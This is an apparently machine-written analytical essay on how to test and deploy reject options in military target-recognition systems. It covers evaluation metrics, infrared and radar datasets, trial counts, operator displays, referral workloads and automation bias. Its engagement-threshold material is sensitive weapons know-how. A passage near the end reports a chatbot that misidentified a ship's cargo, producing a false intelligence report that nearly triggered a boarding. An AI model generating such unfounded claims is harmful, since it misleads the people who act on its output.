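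Another measure is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent acceptance, or FPR95. The tester sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95 per cent of known objects, then reports the unknown acceptance rate. FPR95 can differ greatly from the unknown acceptance rate at the threshold in use. On Chen and colleagues' bird photographs, the softmax threshold that accepted 16 per cent of unknown birds also rejected 24 per cent of known ones. The FPR95 for the same score was 82 per cent.

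Neither measure reflects whether the system gives a known object the right name, so a tank accepted as a truck counts as a success. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) corrects this by plotting the correct classification rate against the unknown acceptance rate. Researchers often report the area under this curve. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) notes that this area cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy on the known classes.

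*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that the area under the OSCR curve does not give the threshold a deployed system needs. It also describes classifiers that assign a probability of 1 to so many objects that no threshold can separate them. The curve then stops before it reaches the low rates of accepting unknown objects that matter for a weapon. A reviewer should therefore ask for the correct classification rate at a specific rate of accepting unknown objects, such as 1 in 1,000, and check that the system can reach that rate.

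Two invented systems illustrate the problem. Testers give each one 100 known and 100 unknown vehicles:

- System A scores 90 of the unknown vehicles below every known one, but scores the other ten, all ambulances, above every known one.
- System B scores 70 of the known vehicles above every unknown one, but mixes the other 30 evenly among the unknowns.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
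| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Unknown vehicles accepted when the system accepts 95% of known ones | 10% | about 83% |
| Known vehicles accepted when the limit on unknown ones is 1% | 0% | about 70% |

System A has a better AUROC and FPR95 than system B, but any threshold at which it accepts at least one real target also makes it accept all ten ambulances. System B can reject every ambulance while missing 30 per cent of the targets. If false acceptances are limited to 1 per cent, only system B is usable, but a buyer comparing the two by AUROC would choose system A.

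### Whether to tune the threshold on other unknown data

Researchers disagree about whether a test should include the step of choosing a threshold. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, say that it should. Their main measure is operational open-set accuracy, which some of the same researchers had introduced earlier with the example of an engineer who must estimate a system's accuracy before deploying it. The tester chooses the threshold on one set of known and unknown images, then applies it unchanged to another. The measure is:

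operational open-set accuracy = w × correct classification rate + (1 − w) × share of unknown objects rejected

Here w is the weight given to known objects. The chosen threshold is the one that makes this sum largest on the first set.

Rabinowitz and colleagues chose thresholds using 10,000 everyday photographs as unknowns, then tested them on other collections. With one of the strongest networks and their own score, accuracy was 88 per cent when the unknowns were plants and 79 per cent when they came from a collection whose makers had carefully excluded anything from the known classes. A measure that needs no fixed threshold was also lower on the second collection, so those unknowns were harder and the threshold alone does not explain the drop.

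Bahavan and colleagues do not use this measure because, they argue, the tuning images often come from a different dataset, so the threshold does not reflect the boundary between the known classes and the unknown ones that resemble them. For example, a threshold tuned on photographs of furniture may be useless for telling one aircraft from another. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) adds that in face recognition the best threshold changes with the software and the conditions of use, so each deployment needs a new one.

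A system still needs a threshold, though these objections are good reasons to distrust a particular one. Bahavan and colleagues prefer the area under the OSCR curve, which involves no threshold, and the correct classification rate at an unknown acceptance rate of 5 per cent. The tester can find the threshold that gives exactly 5 per cent on a test only by using the test's own unknowns, an advantage no deployed system has. Bahavan and colleagues also used images from other datasets as stand-in unknowns when they tuned a training setting of their method.

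Using stand-ins from the same kind of data as the known classes, as in the vein study, answers much of the objection. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) treats half of the training classes as unknown when choosing its settings, which is a serious drawback for a developer with few classes.

A separate weakness is that *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse* sets w in the formula for operational accuracy so that every test object counts equally, which makes accepting an ambulance no worse than rejecting a truck. Suppose a test has equal numbers of known and unknown objects. A loose threshold that correctly classifies 90 per cent of known objects and rejects 85 per cent of unknown ones scores 87.5 per cent. A strict threshold, with rates of 70 and 99 per cent, scores 84.5 per cent. Tuning by this formula would select the loose threshold, which accepts 15 times as many unknown objects.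 Developers of a system that can trigger an engagement should keep the separate tuning data but choose the threshold by a limit on false engagements.

Whatever the measure, the test objects treated as unknown must not belong to any known class. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit which found that more than 40 per cent of a widely used set of "unknown" images overlapped with the known classes, as did about 60 per cent of another collection. A system loses marks for correctly naming such an image, and a threshold tuned on such images will be wrong.

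### Infrared tests

The US Army has released a collection of infrared and visible-light images of military and civilian vehicles for developing target recognition. It is known as DSIAC, after the defence information centre that distributes it. Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, used its infrared images of 11 vehicle classes and withheld different classes from training in three experiments. Their system multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by a score from a second network trained on the same known vehicles as the classifier. They compared the system with an ordinary classifier trained as Vaze and colleagues recommend.

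| Known classes | Withheld classes | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | AUROC of the ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military classes | Pickup, SUV, T-72 tank, ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun | 83% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Five tracked classes | Six wheeled classes | 79% | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Six wheeled classes | Five tracked classes | 70% | 0.87 | 0.80 |

When trained only on tracked vehicles, the ordinary classifier did little better than guessing at distinguishing them from wheeled ones, although people can easily tell tracks from wheels. A likely reason is that classifying tracked vehicles doesn't require a network to learn what wheels look like, the same failure Li and colleagues found with cats and dogs. In the first experiment, a larger network raised accuracy from 83 to 84 per cent but lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82, which also weakens the case that a better classifier is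 better at rejection.

Cuellar and colleagues let the user set the threshold according to how much risk the application can tolerate. A commander therefore cannot tell from their main results how many pickups the system would accept in use. The team also shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, so a system with sharper images might do better.

In an earlier study from 2022, Safaei and colleagues, including researchers at the Army Research Laboratory, did fix a threshold. They randomly chose five of eight DSIAC classes as known and treated the other three as unknown. They repeated this with three different choices of classes. Their system gives each known class its own yes-or-no classifier, which checks the main classifier's answer and rejects the object if the result is below 0.9.

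Rejection was harder at longer distances. From 1,000 to 3,000 metres, the system's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.92 in visible light and from 0.96 to 0.88 in thermal images. The 0.88 result varied by about 0.09 either way between repetitions, so the choice of withheld classes and chance in training could matter as much as distance.

The study also found that two systems with almost the same AUROC differed in accuracy at the threshold. On visible images from all distances, the new system had an AUROC of 0.949 and plain softmax had 0.947. When the systems had to name the five known classes and reject the rest, the new system was 86 per cent accurate and softmax was 81 per cent accurate. These accuracies still combine different errors, since rejecting a tank counts the same as accepting a civilian pickup.

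Others had worked on open-set recognition in radar images before Safaei and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply it to target recognition. Scherreik and Rigling published a paper on the subject in 2016, and *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) also tested the rejection of unknown targets on radar data.

### Radar tests

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes, in any weather and by day or night. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested target recognition mainly on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. In the standard test, the test images differ little from the training images. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), the 3,671 training images come from a radar looking down at 17 degrees, and the 3,203 test images from one looking down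 at 15 degrees.

*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) uses MSTAR to test rejection. In each round, the researchers randomly picked seven of the ten classes as known and used the other three as unknowns. They added easier unknowns, including artificial radar images of other vehicles. For networks trained with sample unknowns, the three withheld MSTAR classes were the hardest to detect. More training examples of each known class significantly improved detection of the withheld classes but made little difference for the other unknowns. The artificial images had different backgrounds from the MSTAR images, which may partly explain why they were easier to detect.

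A more recent radar study illustrates how little some published figures reveal about unknown objects. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) deals with range profiles, which record how strongly a target reflects at each distance along the radar beam, and adds jamming to them. With OpenMax as the rejection method, the system accepted 99.75 per cent of known targets and had an AUROC of 0.905. If both figures come from the same score, they set a minimum for the unknown acceptance rate, u. At every looser threshold the system accepts at least 99.75 per cent of known targets, so:

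AUROC ≥ (1 − u) × 0.9975

u ≥ 1 − 0.905 / 0.9975 ≈ 0.09

At least 9 per cent of unknown targets therefore passed at that threshold, and the two figures are also consistent with close to 100 per cent passing. A reviewer who is given only an AUROC and a very high acceptance rate for known targets should ask what share of unknown targets passed at the same threshold.

### What the usual datasets leave out

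Schumacher and colleagues found in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR because training and test images of a vehicle had the same ground clutter in the background. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* repeats the check with a modern network, testing it on only the background, only the vehicle, and only the outline of the patch that covers the vehicle. Any developer can run this check. If a classifier still labels an image "tank" after someone has removed the tank, a good test result is weak evidence that it can recognize tanks elsewhere.

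The same study uses a much larger radar dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, four viewing angles, two radar bands and five scenes, compared with MSTAR's single grass field. The added variety is an improvement, but anyone who trains on MSTAR's military vehicles and uses ATRNet-STAR's civilian ones as unknowns could get a misleading result. The two datasets differ in scene as well as in vehicles, so a system could reject every civilian vehicle based on its surroundings. A fair test needs both kinds of vehicle imaged in the same places by the same sensor.

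Only two of DSIAC's 11 classes, a pickup and an SUV, are civilian. Neither DSIAC nor MSTAR has a class for ambulances, buses or fire engines, so published results on these datasets provide no direct evidence about the vehicles a reviewer may worry about most. A developer who cites these results still has to test the system on the traffic it will encounter.

Camouflage and decoys need their own tests because, unlike ordinary unknown objects such as buses, they are designed by an opponent to cause errors. Camouflage mainly causes missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. Decoys cause the opposite error, in which the system accepts a false target. Testers should report results for both separately from those for ordinary unknowns, and treat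 them as provisional because opponents will change their methods.

### How many trials a test contains

A test without errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. Rearranging the earlier formula for the smallest sample of non-targets gives the highest rate that fits a clean result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 / number of trials)

For large numbers this is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

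| Independent trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

The word "independent" matters most. Suppose a tester films three ambulances and takes 100 images of each. The images share the same paint, equipment and dents, so if the system rejects one image of an ambulance, it will probably reject the next. Statisticians estimate the loss as follows:

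effective trials = images / (1 + (images per vehicle − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the results for one vehicle are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. At a correlation of 0.1, the 300 images are equivalent to about 28 independent trials, and a test with no errors supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. At a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to three trials, and the upper limit rises to 63 per cent.

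Radar results suggest that the particular vehicle does matter. In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss*, a standard network correctly named 90.5 per cent of images when it had trained on the same individual vehicles, and 84.1 per cent when the test vehicles had different serial numbers. The best method tested raised both figures but left a gap of about 6 points. These results are for naming known classes, though unknown vehicles probably differ from one another in the same way. MSTAR is of little use for testing this, because it includes variants of only two of its classes, the BMP-2 and the T-72.

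The cattle study handles the problem by resampling animals instead of images. Its software draws a random set of cows, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result, repeating the process 2,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives the range of uncertainty. For vehicles, a tester would resample individual ambulances. The method fails when the system makes no errors, because every resample also has none and the range shrinks to zero. In that case the tester should count the vehicles and use the formula for a test with no errors.

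Each condition also needs its own trials. If a tester spreads 300 different ambulances evenly over summer, snow and darkness, only 100 are in snow. If the system makes no errors on those 100, the tester can conclude only that its error rate for ambulances in snow is below about 3 per cent. The 300 ambulances also provide no evidence about fire engines. A tester who withholds three classes has sampled only three of the many kinds of object that the system might meet, however many images there are of each. Cuellar and colleagues' AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 depending on which classes they withheld, so a reviewer should be wary of a result from a single choice of classes.

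### Accuracy figures for the Maven system

Maven is the US military's main software for finding targets in images and other sensor data. Few accuracy figures for it are public. In its first combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building about 80 per cent of the time, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

The best-known figures, from a 2024 Bloomberg report, are less favourable. According to Nordot's account of the report, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and only 30 per cent in snow. Military Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data and says Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The drop from 80 to 60 per cent does not show that the software got worse, because the two figures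 cover different objects and probably different images.

Military Times was still quoting the 2024 figures in 2026, after Maven had changed. It reports that Maven now uses Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to rank targets by importance. It also says the Pentagon has made Maven an official programme and wants all the armed services to adopt it. The 2024 figures are a poor guide to the present version, which may perform better or worse.

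A reviewer of a reject option most needs to know how often the software called a snow-covered ambulance a tank, and how confident it was when it did. The accuracy figures also leave this out. An accuracy of 30 per cent in snow could mean that the software failed to notice most of the tanks, or that it called them something else.

In a 2021 Air Force test, an experimental targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence, Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One, according to Military Times. Simpson blamed the training data. If the system gave each answer a confidence near 90 per cent, a threshold of 0.85 would have accepted nearly all of them, and about three in four of those accepted would have been wrong.

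## Handing doubtful cases to a person

A referral makes an engagement safer only if the person who receives it can judge the object better than the classifier did. An operator who sees only a red box marked "unknown" around an ambulance has little information to judge it by. The information on the screen, the frequency of referrals and the time allowed for an answer all affect the operator's decision.

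### What the operator should see

The operator needs the original image at full resolution, including the surroundings that the detection software cropped out. A person may recognise a red cross that the classifier ignores, but the emblem may be only a few pixels wide in a thumbnail of the vehicle. Remote operators depend on the image most, because the interface is their only sensory connection with the machine (Puscas, 2022, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

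They also need the reason for the rejection, because it determines what to do next:

| Case | Message | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle half hidden behind a wall | "Tank or truck, view blocked" | Wait for another angle |
| Ambulance | "Unlike any known class" | Look for emblems, markings and behaviour |
| Truck in snow | "Conditions unlike the training data" | Treat every label in this scene as doubtful |
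| Any vehicle, seen by a faulty camera | "Infrared camera failed at 14:02" | Use another sensor |

Showing rival labels helps with the half-hidden vehicle, because the operator then knows which difference to look for. The labels are misleading for the ambulance, because the nearest known class is "truck". Softmax scores alone cannot determine which message to show. Measuring the distance from the training data could flag the ambulance, and a separate weather check could flag the snow. Some of these messages will be wrong, so testers should measure how often the stated reason is correct, as they do with labels.

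The same screen should show sensor faults, including those whose only sign is that a display stops showing information. The crew of the Gettysburg did not know that their identification equipment was failing. The operator should also see how much time is left and what the system will do when that time runs out. An operator who reads "15 seconds, then hold fire" can keep checking without fear that a late answer will start an attack.

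All this information competes for attention. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system add complexity, which can compromise human control. A sensible layout would give most of the screen to the image, put the countdown beside it and limit the reason to one line.

The wording of the message also matters. According to Shephard Media's *Cubic DCID-TALON completes assessment*, a rifle scope that Cubic developed to identify soldiers wearing optical tags displays "FRIEND" when the tags return its laser signal and "?" when there are none. People may read the question mark as "enemy", even though it doesn't mean that. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) describes a survey in which about one in four Americans supported a military strike that would kill a civilian, but 53 per cent supported it when the bystander was "unidentified".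 The researchers suggest that people assume an unidentified person is an enemy. The survey asked members of the public a hypothetical question, and trained operators may respond differently. Still, "not identified, may be civilian" would be a safer message than "unidentified".

### An aid that can recognise only friends

Researchers have studied this problem with an aid for infantry. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet responds. If there is no response, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, so the aid can classify people only as "friend" or "unknown".

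Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people decide whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, with and without an automated identification aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. The reliability of "unknown" in this study is the share of the aid's "unknown" answers that turn out to be enemies.

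They needed a way to tell proper use of the aid from blind obedience. Counting how often someone agreed with it would not do, because a soldier might agree after recognising the target unaided. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how readily the person shoots (response bias). If correct decisions cost nothing, the ideal soldier shoots when the evidence favours "enemy" over "friend" by more than this ratio:

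required ratio = (share of friends / share of enemies) × (cost of a false engagement / cost of a missed target)

Suppose a patrol meets 100 enemies and 100 friends, and a false engagement is 20 times as bad as a missed target. Without the aid, a soldier should shoot only if the other evidence is at least 20 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. If the aid recognises 75 of the friends, it answers "unknown" for the 100 enemies and the other 25 friends. An "unknown" target is then an enemy 80 per cent of the time, and the required ratio falls to 5, which is still a good deal of evidence. A soldier relies on the aid too much if "unknown" makes them much more willing to shoot than this, and too little if it does not change their willingness at all.

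Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than those who had to estimate it. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian defence project that included the experiment, adds that people had difficulty making this estimate. Those who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. Belief was only weakly linked to reliance, which the researchers took to mean that belief affects reliance through trust. Correlations in a group of 24 can't establish that order, but the evidence that disclosure helps is stronger because the researchers controlled who was told the reliability.

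A follow-up experiment in the same project compared ways of displaying reliability. People were better at telling enemies from friends when an icon degraded and dimmed as reliability fell. They relied on the identification more appropriately when one display combined it with its reliability instead of showing the two separately.

These experiments were simulations, but *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a live-fire test in which 12 military police soldiers wore darkened goggles and used an identification aid that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects. The sample was small, but the results suggest that an aid's reliability also matters outside simulations.

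The reliability figure that helped people in the simulation would be hard to supply in a war, because it depends on who is present as well as on the equipment. If the patrol in the example moved to a town with 200 civilians without transponders, the aid's "unknown" answers would cover 100 enemies, 25 friends and 200 civilians. The reliability of "unknown" would fall from 80 to 31 per cent, though the aid had not changed. Soldiers who still relied on the 80 per cent figure from their briefing would be far too ready to shoot.

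### Whether to show a numerical confidence

The case for showing a confidence score with the label is that "truck" at 0.51 needs more checking than "truck" at 0.98, and the label alone doesn't show the difference. People do respond to this information. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people a target-detection task with an imperfect aid. The aid was described as either an expert or a novice, and it stated its confidence as 75, 50 or 25 per cent. Participants were more willing to follow the expert aid when its confidence was high.

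The main objection to showing operators confidence scores is that it makes them more willing to trust high-scoring answers. This helps only when high scores go with correct answers, which they may not do for unfamiliar objects. An operator who has learned that a score of 0.99 on a truck is usually right will be least suspicious when the system labels an ambulance a truck with the same score. Operators can also easily mistake the score for the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target.

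Wang, Jamieson and Hollands told their participants how often "unknown" had been right over many cases. A softmax score is the software's own estimate for one case, and it may never have been checked. Their result therefore supports a message such as "in winter tests, 31 of 50 objects with this result were trucks" more than it supports "truck, 0.62". The test record also shows its sample size and date, and it can be withheld where no tests exist.

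Training people to use a confidence score properly may be harder than displaying it. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, a 2025 study of decision aids, found that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not make them use the advice more accurately. Making the aid more transparent had benefits, which favours explaining why the system rejected a case over coaching operators on how much to trust the system.

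When the system rejects an object as unlike anything in its training data, designers should leave the class probabilities off the screen. When the system is unsure which known class an object belongs to, designers could show a few broad confidence bands based on test results. The log should still include the raw scores because an investigator will need them.

### How the threshold changes the operator

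The threshold also determines how often the system alerts the operator, and operators adapt to that frequency. In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is staying at ease when none does. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Missed hazards should reduce reliance, because people start checking for themselves.

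Suppose a system watches 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets, and alerts the operator to possible targets. The developer can choose between two settings:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Other objects flagged, out of 990 | 99 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 50% |
| Share of unflagged objects that are not targets | 99.9% | 99.5% |

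With the sensitive setting, an operator who dismisses every alarm is right 92 per cent of the time but misses all ten targets. With the strict setting, an alarm is worth investigating, but the system misses half the targets. The operator may not notice these misses for a long time, because 99.5 per cent of the cases that raise no alarm are still not targets. Where targets are rare, people will probably learn to distrust an alarm much sooner than they learn to distrust the absence of one.

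In an experiment reported in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), thirty-two students performed a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automated aid. An aid prone to misses appeared to affect only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. Meyer's two habits are therefore not fully independent. One plausible reason is that every false alarm interrupts people, so they come to doubt the whole system, even when it is silent.

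*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) reviewed 20 studies and estimated that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than no aid. Developers who apply that figure to a system that searches for rare targets should also check how often its alarms are right. The sensitive setting in the table classifies 900 of the 1,000 objects correctly, which puts it well above 70 per cent, yet 11 of every 12 alarms are false.

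People's expectations before an alarm also affect how they judge it. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more figures as hostile. They were not significantly better at finding real enemies, and they misidentified slightly more friends and neutral people as hostile, though that last effect was marginal. An alert that reads "possible target" may create such an expectation each time it appears, whereas "please identify" would prompt the same work without suggesting the answer.

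### Whether to reveal the machine's own answer

A system that defers a case still has a best guess, and designers must decide whether to show that guess to the person reviewing the case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using wildlife photographs from conservation work. They varied whether people were told that the AI had deferred the case and whether they saw its prediction. People were significantly more accurate on the deferred photographs when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

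The result makes sense because deferral selects the cases on which the classifier is least reliable. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 per cent of all images but only 60 per cent of those it defers, while a person alone is right on 80 per cent of the deferred images. If the person adopts the classifier's label on a third of them, regardless of whether it is right, the person's accuracy on deferred images falls to about 73 per cent. An operator who has seen the classifier succeed all day has little reason to expect this drop.

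People do not need to adopt a bad answer outright to be harmed by it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to estimate the proportion of blue and orange in a display, showed them a machine's estimate and let them revise their own. The usual measure of its influence is:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

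A weight of 0 means the person ignored the machine's advice, and 1 means the person copied it. Some participants gave less weight to advice far from their own estimate, and others gave it more. The most common strategy was averaging, with the same weight however far away the advice was, so a very wrong recommendation would move a person further than a slightly wrong one. If an operator puts the chance that a vehicle is a target at 20 per cent and the machine displays 90, a weight of 0.5 would produce a revised estimate of 55 per cent. A weight of 0.3, which Love and colleagues give as typical of earlier studies, would produce 41.

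Labels such as "ambulance" and "truck" can't be averaged, and neither experiment put its participants in danger. Still, both findings suggest that the interface should notify the operator of the deferral, show the image and record the operator's own judgement before it reveals any label. If there isn't time for both steps, the interface should leave out the label. For a half-hidden vehicle, showing "tank or truck" without ranking them might keep the useful part of the machine's answer, but developers would have to test whether operators do better with that message or without it.

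### Deferral in breast cancer screening

Medicine has better evidence on deferral, because doctors eventually learn which patients had the disease. CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, decides whether to use an AI system's diagnosis or a clinician's. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. It learns from past cases for which developers have the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome. In simplified form, its rule is:

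defer when the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right at this score

If the AI was right on 70 per cent of past scans that it scored around 0.6, and clinicians were right on 85 per cent, CoDoC defers new scans with similar scores to a clinician. At a score of 0.95, the AI might be right 97 per cent of the time and clinicians 90 per cent, so CoDoC keeps the AI's answer. The boundary for deferral therefore depends on how accurate the clinicians are, whereas Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for rejection.

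On British breast-screening data, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25 per cent compared with the usual two readers and arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent with three of five commercial AI systems. However, the researchers calculated these results from opinions clinicians had already given in ordinary work, assuming they would judge a deferred scan the same way. Bondi and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption. CoDoC also receives only the AI's score, not the image, so an unfamiliar scan with a confident score would be left to the AI.

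Later studies tested related systems with working radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) covered 463,094 women in Germany. The software marked scans it classified as normal with high confidence and warned radiologists who were about to pass a highly suspicious one. It left uncertain scans unmarked. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use it, which could explain some of the difference, although the researchers adjusted for this.

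The Swedish MASAI trial avoided that problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. Two radiologists read every scan in the standard group. In the AI group, one radiologist read the scans that the AI rated as lower risk and two read those it rated as high risk. In results published in 2025, AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same rate of false positives.

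Both studies support using software to direct human attention. Neither shows that a system can safely act alone on the cases it doesn't refer to a person, because a radiologist still looked at every scan. If a weapon engages above its confidence threshold and refers only the remaining cases, no person reviews the ones it acts on. Radiologists can also recall a woman for further tests, so a false alarm leads to worry and a hospital visit.

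### How many referrals two people can handle

Any benefit from deferral disappears if the person has no time to look. The average time available is:

seconds per case = number of operators × 3,600 / referrals per hour

With 100 referrals an hour, two operators have 72 seconds for each. If snow on the road causes the classifier to reject most trucks and referrals rise to 600 an hour, the operators have only 12 seconds for each, at a time when the classifier is least able to help them.

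Averages make the first situation look more comfortable than it is. If a case takes 60 seconds on average, two operators can handle 120 an hour, and 100 referrals keep them busy 83 per cent of the time. But referrals arrive in bunches, and some cases take longer than others. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, the average wait before one of two operators starts on a case is:

average wait = handling time × u² / (1 − u²)

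where u is the share of time that they are busy. At 83 per cent, the wait is about 136 seconds, more than twice the handling time. Cutting referrals from 100 to 80 an hour would reduce it to 48 seconds. For a ship's crew with 15 seconds to decide, even that is useless, and somebody must be free at the moment the case arrives.

If the system refers 600 images an hour and each takes an operator 60 seconds to judge, ten operators would have to work without pause to keep up. Two operators would clear 120 and leave 480 unanswered, so the system's default action when no one answers would decide four cases in five. If the two rushed to finish all 600, they would have 12 seconds for each image, and a deferral rule based on their accuracy at 72 seconds would no longer be valid.

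Developers should measure how accurately operators review cases at several speeds, then set a maximum referral rate based on the slowest pace the mission allows. When referrals exceed that rate, the software can show operators the cases with the least time left first, group repeated views of the same vehicle, and hold fire on everything still waiting. Commanders can add operators or stop the mission, but they should not shorten the queue by lowering the engagement threshold, because the weapon would then attack objects that a person was supposed to check.

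### How a report on a Chinese ship lost its doubt

A doubtful result often passes through several people before anyone acts on it, and each may drop part of the warning. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. As quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), the story relies on unnamed sources, four of them for the plan to intercept the ship.

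A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account, the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The military planned for armed personnel to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* recounts that officials stopped the operation when they discovered that AI had generated the claim. One source called the report "entirely false".

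CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and Hindustan Times reports that neither the command nor the Pentagon had issued a statement. The other outlets repeat CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently. None of these accounts reports whether the chatbot expressed any doubt. If it did, the doubt was likely to be lost in the second use of AI, because a summary can easily turn "the manifest could be consistent with centrifuge parts" into "the ship is carrying centrifuge parts".

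Even if the chatbot was certain, the standard format removed another warning, that a chatbot had made the central inference. Readers expected an analyst's assessment and had no obvious reason to suspect otherwise, so they did not know to ask for the manifest. A rejected image can lose its warning in the same way. An operator may look for 12 seconds at a picture marked "unlike any known class" and type "probable truck", and the next officer may see only "truck" on a target list.

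Designers can prevent much of this by keeping a record of the doubt with each finding. The original image or document, the software's result, the reason for any rejection and the name of the person who overrode it should stay attached to the finding in fields that a summarising tool cannot rewrite. If any of them is missing, the recipient's software should display the object as unverified and block its transfer to a target list.

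## Checking whether the person corrects the machine

An operator who fails to correct the software makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong prompt, such as approving an attack on an ambulance that the software labeled "truck". The operator makes an error of omission by doing nothing because no prompt came, such as never examining a missile launcher that the software overlooked. Testers need to measure both, because an operator who questions every label may still never look at the unlabeled parts of the image.

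Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call such errors automation bias only when the operator could have found evidence against the machine with reasonable effort. An operator who approves the attack while a red cross is clearly visible on the screen may be biased. If the operator has only a blurred thumbnail, or three seconds for each image, the problem is a bad display or too much work, and training in scepticism will not fix it.

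### Why people follow a machine that is wrong

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment comparing people who had a computer aid with people who did the same task alone. According to Coco's summary in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023), the aided group did better than the unaided group when the aid worked properly but worse when it made a mistake, although they were free to ignore it. An aid can therefore raise average performance while making people worse at catching its errors, which is the supervisor's job.

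Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same error. A reviewer who looked only at the pilots with the automated checklist would therefore blame the automation for some errors that pilots would have made anyway.

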